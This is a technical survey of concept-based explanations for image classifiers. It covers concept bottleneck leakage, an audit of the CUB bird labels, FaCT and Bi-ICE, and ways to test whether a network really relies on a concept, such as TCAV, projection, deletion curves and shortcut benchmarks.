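An analyst who studies a finished network has to work out which concepts it uses. A network can instead be built to compute its answer from concept scores. A reviewer can then see how much each concept contributed to the answer, but still needs to find out what each score measures.

### Two stages, one of them readable

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ computes the answer from those scores alone:

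$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Koh and colleagues used ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, to grade knee x-rays for osteoarthritis. They also used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to tell 200 bird species apart. The bird photographs come from CUB, now the usual test for models of this kind.

The label predictor is easy to read because it has few inputs and each has a name. A person who sees that a beak is straight can set the "curved beak" score to zero and get a new answer. The concept predictor, however, is an ordinary deep network. Training rewards it for scoring "curved beak" correctly, regardless of which pixels it uses.

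Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, and in sequential training it learns from the concept predictor's scores. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. Koh and colleagues favoured joint training, but it lets errors in the final answer shape the concept scores. Suppose two species both have curved beaks. A joint model could score one at 0.99 and the other at 0.90. Both scores mean "curved beak", yet the label predictor can tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage.

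Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured leakage by training x-ray models with a single concept. For one of the ten signs, predicting the grade from the sign's true value gave an average error of 0.80. Independent and sequential training gave similar errors, 0.79 and 0.75. Joint training gave 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it reached with all ten signs. The jointly trained model's score for that sign must have carried a lot of information about the grade besides the sign itself.

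### The right concept from the wrong place

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for single concepts, using bird pictures in which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour", the maps from three gradient-based methods all missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so keeping the answer out of the concept predictor's training did not solve the problem. The researchers showed examples but did not count how often the maps failed, and they acknowledged that the heatmap methods might be poorly suited to these models, so the evidence was only suggestive and needed a better test.

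*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, some covering the whole bird and others centred on its eye. One map for "dagger-shaped bill" highlighted a plausible region, but the model used the same pixels for other concepts in that picture. A reviewer who saw only that map might have approved it, so it helps to compare the maps for several concepts.

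Concept bottleneck models may base concepts on the wrong parts of an image partly because of how the training images are labelled. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that without tests on data labelled image by image, people may wrongly assume that these models can't learn to use the right parts. In the version of CUB that Koh and colleagues prepared, every picture of a species has the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every label correctly, including leg colour when the legs are hidden.

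### Auditing the bird benchmark

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-level labels with the original annotations of individual pictures. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. They disagreed because some parts were out of sight, the majority vote that produced the species labels had removed differences between sexes and plumages, and the single annotator for each picture sometimes made mistakes. Keeping only the annotations marked as most certain raised agreement to just 84 per cent.

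Ordinary bottleneck models match about 95 per cent of the species-level labels, but a model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would match 82 per cent. A model that scores higher must be predicting attributes that are typical of the species, whether or not they are visible.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true per-image concepts alone, and the best one identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time. Published bottleneck models reach more than 70 per cent. The annotations are noisy, and an image model may detect degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label leaves out, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict upper limit. Still, it is unclear where the bottleneck models' extra accuracy comes from.

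A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a short list of numbers as well as a score, and predicts the class from the lists. The CEM in the audit reached 76.9 per cent accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on its concept scores reached only 69.7. With per-image labels, the figures were 67.5 and 52.2 per cent. A reviewer who reads only a CEM's scores therefore misses some of what determines its answer.

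The rest enters through the scores themselves. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score could draw on. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which the output at each position depends on one small patch, and took the highest score over all positions. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the scores.

| Area behind each position | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
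|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the extra information about the species disappears once a score can depend only on a 33 × 33 patch. Smaller patches also lose real evidence, since a wing's shape doesn't fit into 9 × 9 pixels. Training the 33-pixel version jointly with the species labels raised species accuracy to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6. The networks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't exactly isolate the effect of patch size.

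Scores in a standard model also tend to rise together. Saralajew and colleagues found that 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores came from the lengths of the activation and weight vectors rather than the angle between them. A high "curved beak" score may therefore mostly reflect how strongly the picture activated the whole layer.

### How far the peak is from the body part

Because each BagNet score comes from a known patch, no heatmap method is needed to find its evidence. Saralajew and colleagues used this to measure spatial faithfulness, meaning how close a concept's strongest activation lies to the body part it describes. If the peak is in column $v$ and row $u$ of the feature map, the centre of its patch is at pixel $(16+8v,\;16+8u)$. CUB marks the position of each visible body part with a point, so the error is

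$$d=\frac{\text{distance from patch centre to body part}}{224}$$

where 224 is the width of the image in pixels. The location counts as correct if $d$ is below 0.15, or about 34 pixels. For example, a peak in column 10 and row 4 lies at pixel $(96,48)$. If the concept is "black tail" and the tail is at $(180,150)$, the distance is 132 pixels and $d$ is 0.59, far outside the limit.

The test covers about 70,000 image–concept pairs in which the concept was present, the model predicted it and the part was visible. The table gives the share of peaks in the right place:

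| Body part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is the best place to recognise a species. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut, but tails and legs were still almost entirely misplaced. These parts are small and near the edge of the bird, which may explain some of the misses. The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether a peak was closer to its own part than to another part with the same attribute, such as the same colour. The species-level model passed 51.9 per cent of the time and the per-image model 56.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

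These numbers describe only the patch-based model, because ordinary bottleneck models and CEMs don't provide comparable maps. Saralajew and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Huang and colleagues, in which most concepts of ordinary bottleneck models failed a similar test. They also checked a CEM by blurring the body part behind each concept. The concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a reviewer could not have explained why from the concept scores.

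Misplaced evidence also undermines manual corrections. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the label predictor has learned to use it as evidence of the species. A person who changes the score after looking at the beak is then supplying a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, and their results cover only one dataset. For that dataset, the results are a good reason to distrust a concept's name until someone has checked where its evidence lies.

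Newer bottleneck models avoid hand-made labels but leave this gap open. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from CLIP's image encoder and approximate its output $e$ by a few concepts' text embeddings $c_j$:

$$e=\sum_j w_j c_j+\varepsilon$$

The method discards the residual $\varepsilon$ and trains a linear layer on the rest, so each concept's contribution to a class is easy to compute. This model averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier that used the whole output. However, the amounts $w_j$ still come from an encoder whose workings people can't interpret. The method prompts a language model to exclude shortcuts such as background features when picking the concepts, but if the encoder's output contains information about the background, some of it may still be attributed to a concept that seems relevant.

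### FaCT and its two exact sums

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to make both stages readable by combining a B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder. Their model computes each concept's activation as a sum of contributions from pixels, and each class score as a sum of contributions from concepts.

An ordinary unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$. A B-cos unit has no constant $b$, scales its weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$), and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

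$$h(x)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat w,x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

The unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. With $B=2$, $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $x=(3,4)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $3\times0.6=1.8$. Moritz Böhle, who helped design B-cos networks, told CVPR Daily that training aligns the network's matrix with important features in the input. Heatmaps drawn from the weights should then resemble those features.

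For any one input, the cosine is just a number. The unit therefore multiplies the input by the weights $\tilde w(x)=\lvert\cos(\hat w,x)\rvert^{B-1}\,\hat w$, here $(0.6,0)$. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x)=\tilde W_n\cdots\tilde W_2\,\tilde W_1\,x=\tilde W(x)\,x$$

The network is linear in this sense only, because the matrix changes with every input.

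The sparse autoencoder sits in the middle of the network and turns the activations $F$ into concept amounts $U$, usually keeping only the 16 or 32 largest at each position. It then rebuilds the activations as $\hat F=VU$, and the upper layers receive $\hat F$ instead of $F$. Whatever the dictionary fails to capture therefore can't affect the answer. The autoencoder has no constant terms, because a constant would add to the score without belonging to any pixel or concept.

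With $p$ for positions in the layer and $i$ for pixel values, the two sums are

$$\sum_p U_{p,k}=\sum_i \tilde W_{k,i}(x)\,x_i$$

for the total activation of concept $k$, and

$$f_y=\sum_k\sum_p \tilde W^{\,y}_{p,k}(U)\,U_{p,k}$$

for the score of class $y$. The terms of the first sum form the concept's heatmap at full image resolution. In the second, the inner sum is the concept's contribution to the class. An analyst can place autoencoders at several depths and calculate how much an early concept adds to a later one. In one picture, a concept for yellow in an early layer contributed 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" score, and a concept for curves contributed 2.9 per cent of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

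Adding the autoencoder to a trained B-cos network lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and raised the time to classify 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112. The accuracy baseline is the same B-cos network without the autoencoder, so the comparison excludes any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of a conventional one.

### Are the concepts consistent, and do they matter?

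Earlier checks of consistency compared concepts with body parts that people had outlined, but FaCT also finds concepts that nobody outlined, such as a ship's mast. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore use DINOv2, a separate vision network, to compare what a concept highlights in different pictures. For image $I$, they average DINOv2's features over the image, weighted by the concept's heatmap, to get a vector $e_I$. The consistency of the concept is

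$$\sum_{I\ne J}S_I\,S_J\cos(e_I,e_J)$$

where $S_I$ is the concept's share of activation in image $I$. They average this over all concepts and subtract the value for random heatmaps. In a ResNet-50, single channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09 and FaCT's concepts 0.37. The score also agreed fairly well with ratings from the participants in their user study.

A concept can score well for consistency and still have the wrong name, as a "tail" concept that always highlights the head would. The calculation uses only the strongest 5 per cent of activating images (or ten images, if that is more), so it can miss other uses of a concept, a problem it shares with pages of top examples.

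To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took 400 images from 50 classes and deleted concepts from most to least important. The class score and accuracy fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, the measure of random variation that Fel and colleagues used. The advantage was largest in early layers. The Sobol indices were at some disadvantage because, with thousands of concepts, the researchers could use only 4 sampling designs instead of the usual 32, and even these took more than 32,000 runs per image.

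Some of the early fall came from deleting a few concepts in the early layers that were active in every image, probably because they rebuild the average activation. Deleting them did great damage, but FaCT's ranking still came out ahead when the researchers protected them from deletion. A reviewer should still check how much these concepts contribute to a score, because a concept that is active in every image explains little about any one of them.

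The main case study is a basketball photograph that a FaCT model classified as volleyball. Ordinary heatmaps for the two classes did not show why. Among the concepts that contributed most, four supported both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept supported only volleyball, and another only basketball. This comparison is possible because all classes share one dictionary of concepts. Fel and colleagues' method builds separate concepts for each class. When the researchers applied it, both classes' lists included what looked like the same floor, but nothing linked the two concepts.

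The shared concepts explain why both scores were high, but the choice of volleyball depends on the two concepts that the classes don't share. An automatic naming method labeled these "volleyball" and "basketball". A reviewer learns little from being told that the model chose volleyball because of a volleyball concept. The concept's heatmap or its links to earlier layers might reveal more, and deleting the concept would show whether the answer changes.

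### What "faithful by design" covers

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call FaCT's explanations faithful by design. The contributions add up exactly to the output and describe the calculation that produced it, but other ways of dividing up the output are also exact. In the small unit with $x=(3,4)$ and output 1.8, FaCT's rule assigns 1.8 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8.

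| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.80 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 1.80 | −1.20 |

Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input then points exactly along the weights. So $x_2$ affects the output through the cosine, which the B-cos sum treats as fixed. In a whole network, the heatmap shows what each pixel added given the matrix $\tilde W(x)$, but not which pixels shaped the matrix itself. Freezing attention in a language model similarly hides the influence of some words.

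A similar question arises when the autoencoder keeps only the largest amounts. If the limit is 16, the concept with the seventeenth-largest amount is set to zero, and the sum doesn't show which concepts displaced it.

Exactness isn't unique to B-cos networks either. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that any piecewise linear function can be written in the same input-dependent form, so an ordinary ReLU network without constants also has an exact sum, even if its heatmaps look like noise. The deletion test result and the removal of the residual support FaCT, and the exact sum adds little to that support.

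The researchers also state that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable, and some of FaCT's concepts made little sense to people. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different sparsity settings learned similar but not identical concepts, so the dictionary isn't unique. FaCT still improves on an ordinary bottleneck model in the bird example, because if its "tail" concept drew on the head, the pixel sum should show that, and a reviewer could rename the concept.

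### What Bi-ICE adds

*Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024; published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026) replaces only the final classifier of a pretrained network. The new module adapts its concept vectors to each image, and a single table records how much of each concept every patch received.

The module starts with a learned set of concept vectors. The vectors compete for the image's patches through attention, and each one is updated with information from the patches it wins. The module then rebuilds every patch as a mixture of the updated concepts. With $\Phi_{p,k}$ for the amount of concept $k$ in patch $p$, $L$ for the number of patches, $u_k$ for the concept's updated content and $P_y$ for the weights of class $y$, the class score is

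$$f_y=\sum_k\Bigl(\frac1L\sum_p\Phi_{p,k}\Bigr)(u_k\cdot P_y)$$

Each column of $\Phi$ is a map of one concept, and the column's average multiplied by $u_k\cdot P_y$ is that concept's exact contribution. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell only slightly, from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. On CUB, the accuracy of a large vision transformer rose from 87.7 to 90.3 per cent with concept labels and to 90.1 per cent without them.

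The labelled version can learn from annotations that mark which patches contain a concept, so training rewards the model for finding a black eye at the eye. This addresses the weakness that the CUB audit found in labels for whole species. In the published examples, the maps for eye and leg colour fall on the eyes and legs. The model that produced these maps was trained with such annotations, so they show that the module can learn locations from human annotations, but not that it can find them without that help.

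For one patch in a picture of a Brandt's cormorant, Hong and colleagues report 0.66 for "black leg" and 0.31 for "grey leg", and call these amounts contributions. They are values of $\Phi$, which measures how much of a concept the patch received. They are easy to misread as the amount each concept added to the class score, which $\Phi$ does not measure.

The content $u_k$ also takes in information from every patch the concept attends to, so a bright square over the leg doesn't prove that the evidence came from the leg. The same is true of other activation maps in vision transformers. Hong and colleagues did find that adding or deleting concepts in order of their scores changed accuracy faster than a random order did. However, a random order is a weaker baseline than the rival importance measures in FaCT's test. FaCT also traces each concept back to the pixels, which Bi-ICE's table does not.

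## Testing whether the model relies on an attributed concept

A model relies on a concept if changing that concept, with everything else held fixed, would change its output. Researchers can't make that change perfectly, so they approximate it. The weakest tests change the activations slightly, and stronger ones remove the concept from the activations or the image.

### A small step along the concept vector

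Kim and colleagues built their test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), on the sensitivity score. Let $h_k(a)$ be the score of class $k$ for the activations $a$ of one layer, and scale the concept vector $v$ to length 1. The sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along the vector:

$$S=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score of a class is the share of its images with a positive $S$. If "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras, a small step towards "striped" would raise the model's zebra score for nine out of ten zebra images.

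Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the TCAV scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test rejected vectors for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If the sensitivity is 0.01 for nine images and −5 for the tenth, the score is still 0.9. If only a linear layer follows the layer being tested, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

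*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes this sensitivity as correlational. That is a fair description of the vector, which comes from labelled examples and can pick up whatever tends to accompany the concept. The derivative itself is an exact property of the network, but it covers only a tiny step. Consider a network with two concepts, both at 1:

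$$\text{output}=\min(1,\;c_1+c_2)$$

The sum is 2, so the output is 1, and a small change in either concept does not affect it. The gradient is therefore zero for both concepts, although removing both would change the output to 0.

Abid and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Explaining a Model's Mistakes*, take a large step instead. Their conceptual explanation score is

$$p_y(a+\delta v)-p_y(a)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. A positive score suggests that the network would have been more likely to get the picture right with more of the concept in it. They set $\delta$ to 10,000 and report that the results don't depend much on this choice. The actual distance also depends on the length of $v$, but a long step can end at activations that no real image produces.

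A long step can find reliance that the gradient misses. If both concepts in the example are at 0.6, the gradient is still zero, but lowering one of them to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.6. If both are at 1, lowering one to 0 has no effect on the output.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Schwalbe describes a simple way to remove a concept, which is to project the activations onto the plane at right angles to its vector:

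$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v$$

The analyst then runs the rest of the network on $a'$. If the class score falls, the network was using something along that direction.

Removing a concept tests whether the network's answer depends on it, while adding the concept tests whether it can change the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes this distinction in testing whether language models' written reasoning matches their answers. For example, adding a large amount of the "snow" concept might make a network label many pictures as sled dogs, even if it ignored the snow in the original photographs.

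*Why Fake?* (2026) copies the concept values of one image into the activations of another, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs a deepfake detector on the result. Accuracy in this transfer test was 87.34 per cent. In a second test, adding or removing selected concepts corrected 99.8 per cent of misclassified samples. The second result is weaker evidence that the detector relies on the concepts, because the researchers could choose the edits that flipped the answer.

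Projection also removes part of every other concept that isn't at right angles to $v$. Suppose "watermark" is $(1,0)$, "whiskers" is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a picture of a puma without a watermark has activations $(1.2,\,1.6)$. Removing "watermark" leaves $(0,\,1.6)$, which lowers the whisker score from 2 to 1.28. If the "puma" score depends on whiskers, it falls too, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the network relied on a watermark.

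Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe several partial remedies. P-ClArC, a method for correcting networks, does not set the concept to zero but to its average $v\cdot\bar z$ in images without the concept:

$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot\bar z)\,v$$

Images without the concept then stay roughly where they were. The analyst should also compute the vector from images of a single class, so that it doesn't include differences between classes. Delzer and Bender prefer pattern vectors because noise affects them less than it affects a classifier's weights. The same projection applies to every class, so these steps don't help when a concept is a shortcut for one class and proper evidence for another.

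### When either concept is enough

In the example with both concepts at 1, removing either $c_1$ or $c_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, would give each concept a credit of 0.5. This shows that both concepts matter, but not that either one alone is enough to produce an output of 1.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction whichever other concepts the analyst erases. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. In both cases, "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", the example has two abductive explanations,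 $\{c_1\}$ and $\{c_2\}$, and one contrastive explanation, $\{c_1,c_2\}$.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set would change the prediction while leaving the sufficient set intact, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set. One of the researchers' three search algorithms uses this fact to look for both kinds of explanation together.

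The definition is expensive to check. With 300 concepts, proving that one of them is sufficient could take $2^{299}$ runs, one for each way of erasing the others. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original, a property they call monotonicity. A single run with all the other concepts erased is then enough. They present evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the class. Suppose the network answers "yes" if

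$$2a+2b-3c>0$$

and all three concepts are at 1. With only $a$ kept, the score is 2, so the quick check accepts $\{a\}$ as sufficient. Erasing only $b$ gives −1, which changes the answer.

The method takes its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, so it needs no labelled images. It maps the vision model's activations into CLIP's space, erases concepts there, maps the result back and runs the rest of the model. One of its three erasure methods is new, and sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero while keeping the scores of the other listed concepts. In the puma example it would produce $(0,\,2.5)$, which has a "watermark" score of 0 and still has a whisker score of 2. This protects only the concepts on the list, and the new activations may be less like those of a real picture.

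Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs and satellite images, with 150 to 300 concepts each. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search with the new erasure method found an average of 42.5 abductive and 8.0 contrastive explanations per image. Also testing explanations found for other images raised the averages to 547.7 and 1,601.7. These are too many to read, but ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image in most of the groups they studied. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones.

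The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for the model's prediction on some images of ships, and "forest" was sufficient on some images of deer. Reviewers therefore have a reason to test ships and deer against other backgrounds. Less plausibly, "fairy" and "coal" were among CLIP's five most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops. The "fairy" vector presumably represents something else in these images, so the erasure test can correctly identify a direction the model relies on even when the direction is misnamed. VGG19's explanations were the least plausible, and the researchers suspect that the mapping to CLIP's space may be the cause.

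"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Two of the erasure methods keep the residual, the part of the activations that the listed concepts don't cover, so the named concepts are sufficient only in combination with it. The third method, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations from the listed concepts alone. With VGG19, this often changed the prediction before the researchers erased any concepts, so they dropped SPLiCE for that network.

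### The watermark on the safe

Attribution and removal can lead to different conclusions, as they did for the photograph of a safe with a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues had found that several VGG-16 filters responded to the watermark and contributed to the score for "safe". To test whether these filters were decisive, they set the 20 most relevant filters in the watermarked region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

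Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on proper features of safes and works correctly when there is no watermark. That is reasonable for this photograph, but the metal door and the watermark may each be enough to produce the answer "safe", like $c_1$ and $c_2$. Switching off the watermark filters would then change nothing here, but adding a watermark to a picture of some other metal box could still produce the answer "safe". A reviewer could test this by adding the watermark to pictures of other objects, or by covering the door and keeping the watermark.

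One of these filters also responds to the puma's whiskers, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes instead of deleting the filter everywhere. For the same reason, if zeroing that filter lowered the "puma" score in a watermarked photograph, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the model had relied on the whiskers or the watermark.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The deletion and insertion tests used on ConEx's maps also work with concepts in place of pixels. In the example with two concepts, the deletion curve stays at 1 after the first concept is removed and falls to 0 after the second is removed too. The test therefore shows that the model relies on the two concepts jointly, which removing only one at a time would miss. It can't show which concept to rank first, because both orders give the same curve.

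A short version of the test keeps or removes only the top few concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the result with keeping or removing the same number of concepts chosen at random from those that contributed positively to the prediction. On the CUB bird pictures, keeping only the top five concepts for each image gave the same accuracy as keeping them all, 76.46 per cent. This is partly expected, because the method picks the concepts that support the predicted class. The random comparison helps show how much the ranking adds.

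Some concept deletion tests can hardly fail. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) writes a class score as a sum of concept contributions $s_j$ and removes the top $n$ by subtraction:

$$f'=f-\sum_{j\in\text{top }n}s_j$$

The fall in the score is then exactly the sum of the contributions removed. This confirms the arithmetic, but a reviewer learns nothing new about CLIP from it, especially since $f$ is itself a score rebuilt from the concepts. The same problem affects any network in which only a weighted sum follows the concepts. Ranking concepts by their contributions gives the steepest possible fall in such a network, even if the concepts have the wrong names. Deletion is more informative in earlier layers, where FaCT also had its largest lead over other rankings.

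The main problem with removing pixels is that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. A score may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the network performs poorly on pictures full of black squares. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several proposed solutions. One of them, ROAR, retrains the network on the altered pictures. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels carried information that the remaining ones can't replace. But the retrained network isn't the one being tested, and it may have learned to use other evidence.

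The shape of the gap can also reveal the class, since a blacked-out region shaped like a bird still looks like a bird. ROAD, a later method, fills the gaps with estimated pixels and doesn't retrain the model. ConEx's scores raise a separate concern because ConEx sets its weights by masking.

Edits to activations need a similar safeguard. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a concept edit only if it stays within the range of values the concept takes on real inputs, or uses values sampled from those inputs. This would rule out many very long steps along a concept vector. However, the combination of concept values may still be new to the network, even if each value is ordinary.

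### Editing the input

The most direct test changes the concept in the input and runs the whole network again. Averaged over many images, the difference is the causal concept effect:

$$\text{average of}\;\bigl[f(x_{\text{with}})-f(x_{\text{without}})\bigr]$$

where $x_{\text{with}}$ and $x_{\text{without}}$ are two versions of the same image. No concept vector is involved, so a faulty vector can't distort the result. As *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out, researchers can also apply the same edits to several independently trained networks and compare them, which they can't do with edits to one network's activations.

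Abid and Zou checked their score by editing an input. The ImageNet photographs of Granny Smith apples are always in colour, and SqueezeNet, a small classifier, fails to recognise the apples in greyscale. They blended one of these photographs with its greyscale version in small steps. As the colour faded, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell until the network predicted "mortar", and the score for adding "greenness" rose. They repeated this with 25 photographs. The edit shows that the network depends on colour, and the rising score shows that the greenness vector captures this dependence.

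Colour is easy to remove from a picture, but to remove a dog, an editor has to invent the grass behind it, and the invented grass may affect the network's output. The video study regenerates the input and, as a control, deletes an equal number of randomly chosen items. If the random deletions lower the score just as much, the drop is little evidence that the network relies on the concept. Even a clean edit can miss a concept the network uses, because, as in the example with two concepts, removing one of two interchangeable concepts doesn't change the output.

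### Networks with known shortcuts

Researchers can validate a test only on networks whose behaviour they already know, so they train some networks for this purpose. Abid and Zou trained seven classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal. In each classifier's training pictures, one animal always appeared with the same other concept, such as dogs with snow. They then showed each classifier 50 pictures of that animal without the concept, and its accuracy dropped. For each picture, they checked whether the missing concept was among the three highest-scoring of their 156 concepts.

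In most of the seven networks, the method found the shortcut in more than 90 per cent of the pictures, and for dogs and snow it did so every time. It found the shortcut far less often in a control network trained without shortcuts. In two of the seven networks, it succeeded in less than 60 per cent of the pictures. The concepts in those two were harder to learn, because carpets varied a lot and horses filled little of the picture. Adding up the scores of five pictures raised the success rate above 80 per cent for both.

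Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They used accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth for how much each network relied on the image. It is approximate because a network that can use either the image or the caption would also do well without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched this ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, whereas for cucumbers the balance depended on how reliable the captions had been.

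FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic birds, builds each bird from separate parts, such as a beak and wings, so researchers can remove a part cleanly. Because the training pictures include birds with missing parts, removing a part gives the network a less unusual input than covering it with a black square would. The species differ in known parts, but a particular network may use only some of them, so researchers still have to remove parts to measure which ones it uses.

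Finding a shortcut is harder when nobody knows what to look for. Delzer and Bender tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of many images so that a person can recognise the different strategies a network uses. In their hardest setting, the shortcut pointed to the correct class in 98 per cent of the images in each class, and to the wrong one in only eight training images per class. One network was meant to classify images by the brightness of a small square but used the brightness of the background instead. It was right on 97.5 per cent of the validation images, which had the same shortcut, but on only 51.1 per cent of a balanced test set.

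SpRAy sorted the images of squares almost perfectly but did much worse on portraits in which a watermark's opacity indicated whether the person was smiling. In one class, only 6 of the 30 images it flagged as exceptions were exceptions. For a network that used gender to predict blond hair, the clusters often followed the background colour, and the researchers got no usable labels. So finding no suspicious cluster doesn't rule out a complex shortcut.

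Correcting a network also tests whether it relies on a shortcut. If accuracy then improves on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the network had probably been using it. Delzer and Bender compared projection along the shortcut's vector (P-ClArC) with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which changes each training image just enough to flip the network's answer. A teacher (a human expert or another model) then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

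The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Projection used the true shortcut labels, which CFKD does not need.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Projection | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
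| Tissue images | Colour cast | 55.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the study's nine settings, but Bender had also helped to develop it, so the comparison isn't fully independent. In a version of the tissue task with a weaker shortcut, CFKD brought no improvement, while projection raised accuracy from 75.4 to 81.5 per cent. Projection was the only one of the three explanation-based methods that helped in every setting. For blond hair, its gain was small but CFKD's was larger, so projection's result doesn't show that the network hardly used gender. A single vector may describe gender poorly. The results also depended on luck in choosing settings, because the validation data contained only two images for each rare combination.

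### Randomising the network's weights

Another check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the new explanation looks the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which heatmaps from randomised networks resembled those from the trained one. This check can only reject an explanation, not confirm it, because an explanation that changes may have been wrong both times.

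When an analyst randomises layers to test a concept explanation, the expected result depends on which layers they randomise. Randomising the layers above a concept detector correctly leaves the detector's heatmap unchanged, but it should change a TCAV score or a relevance map that starts from the class score.

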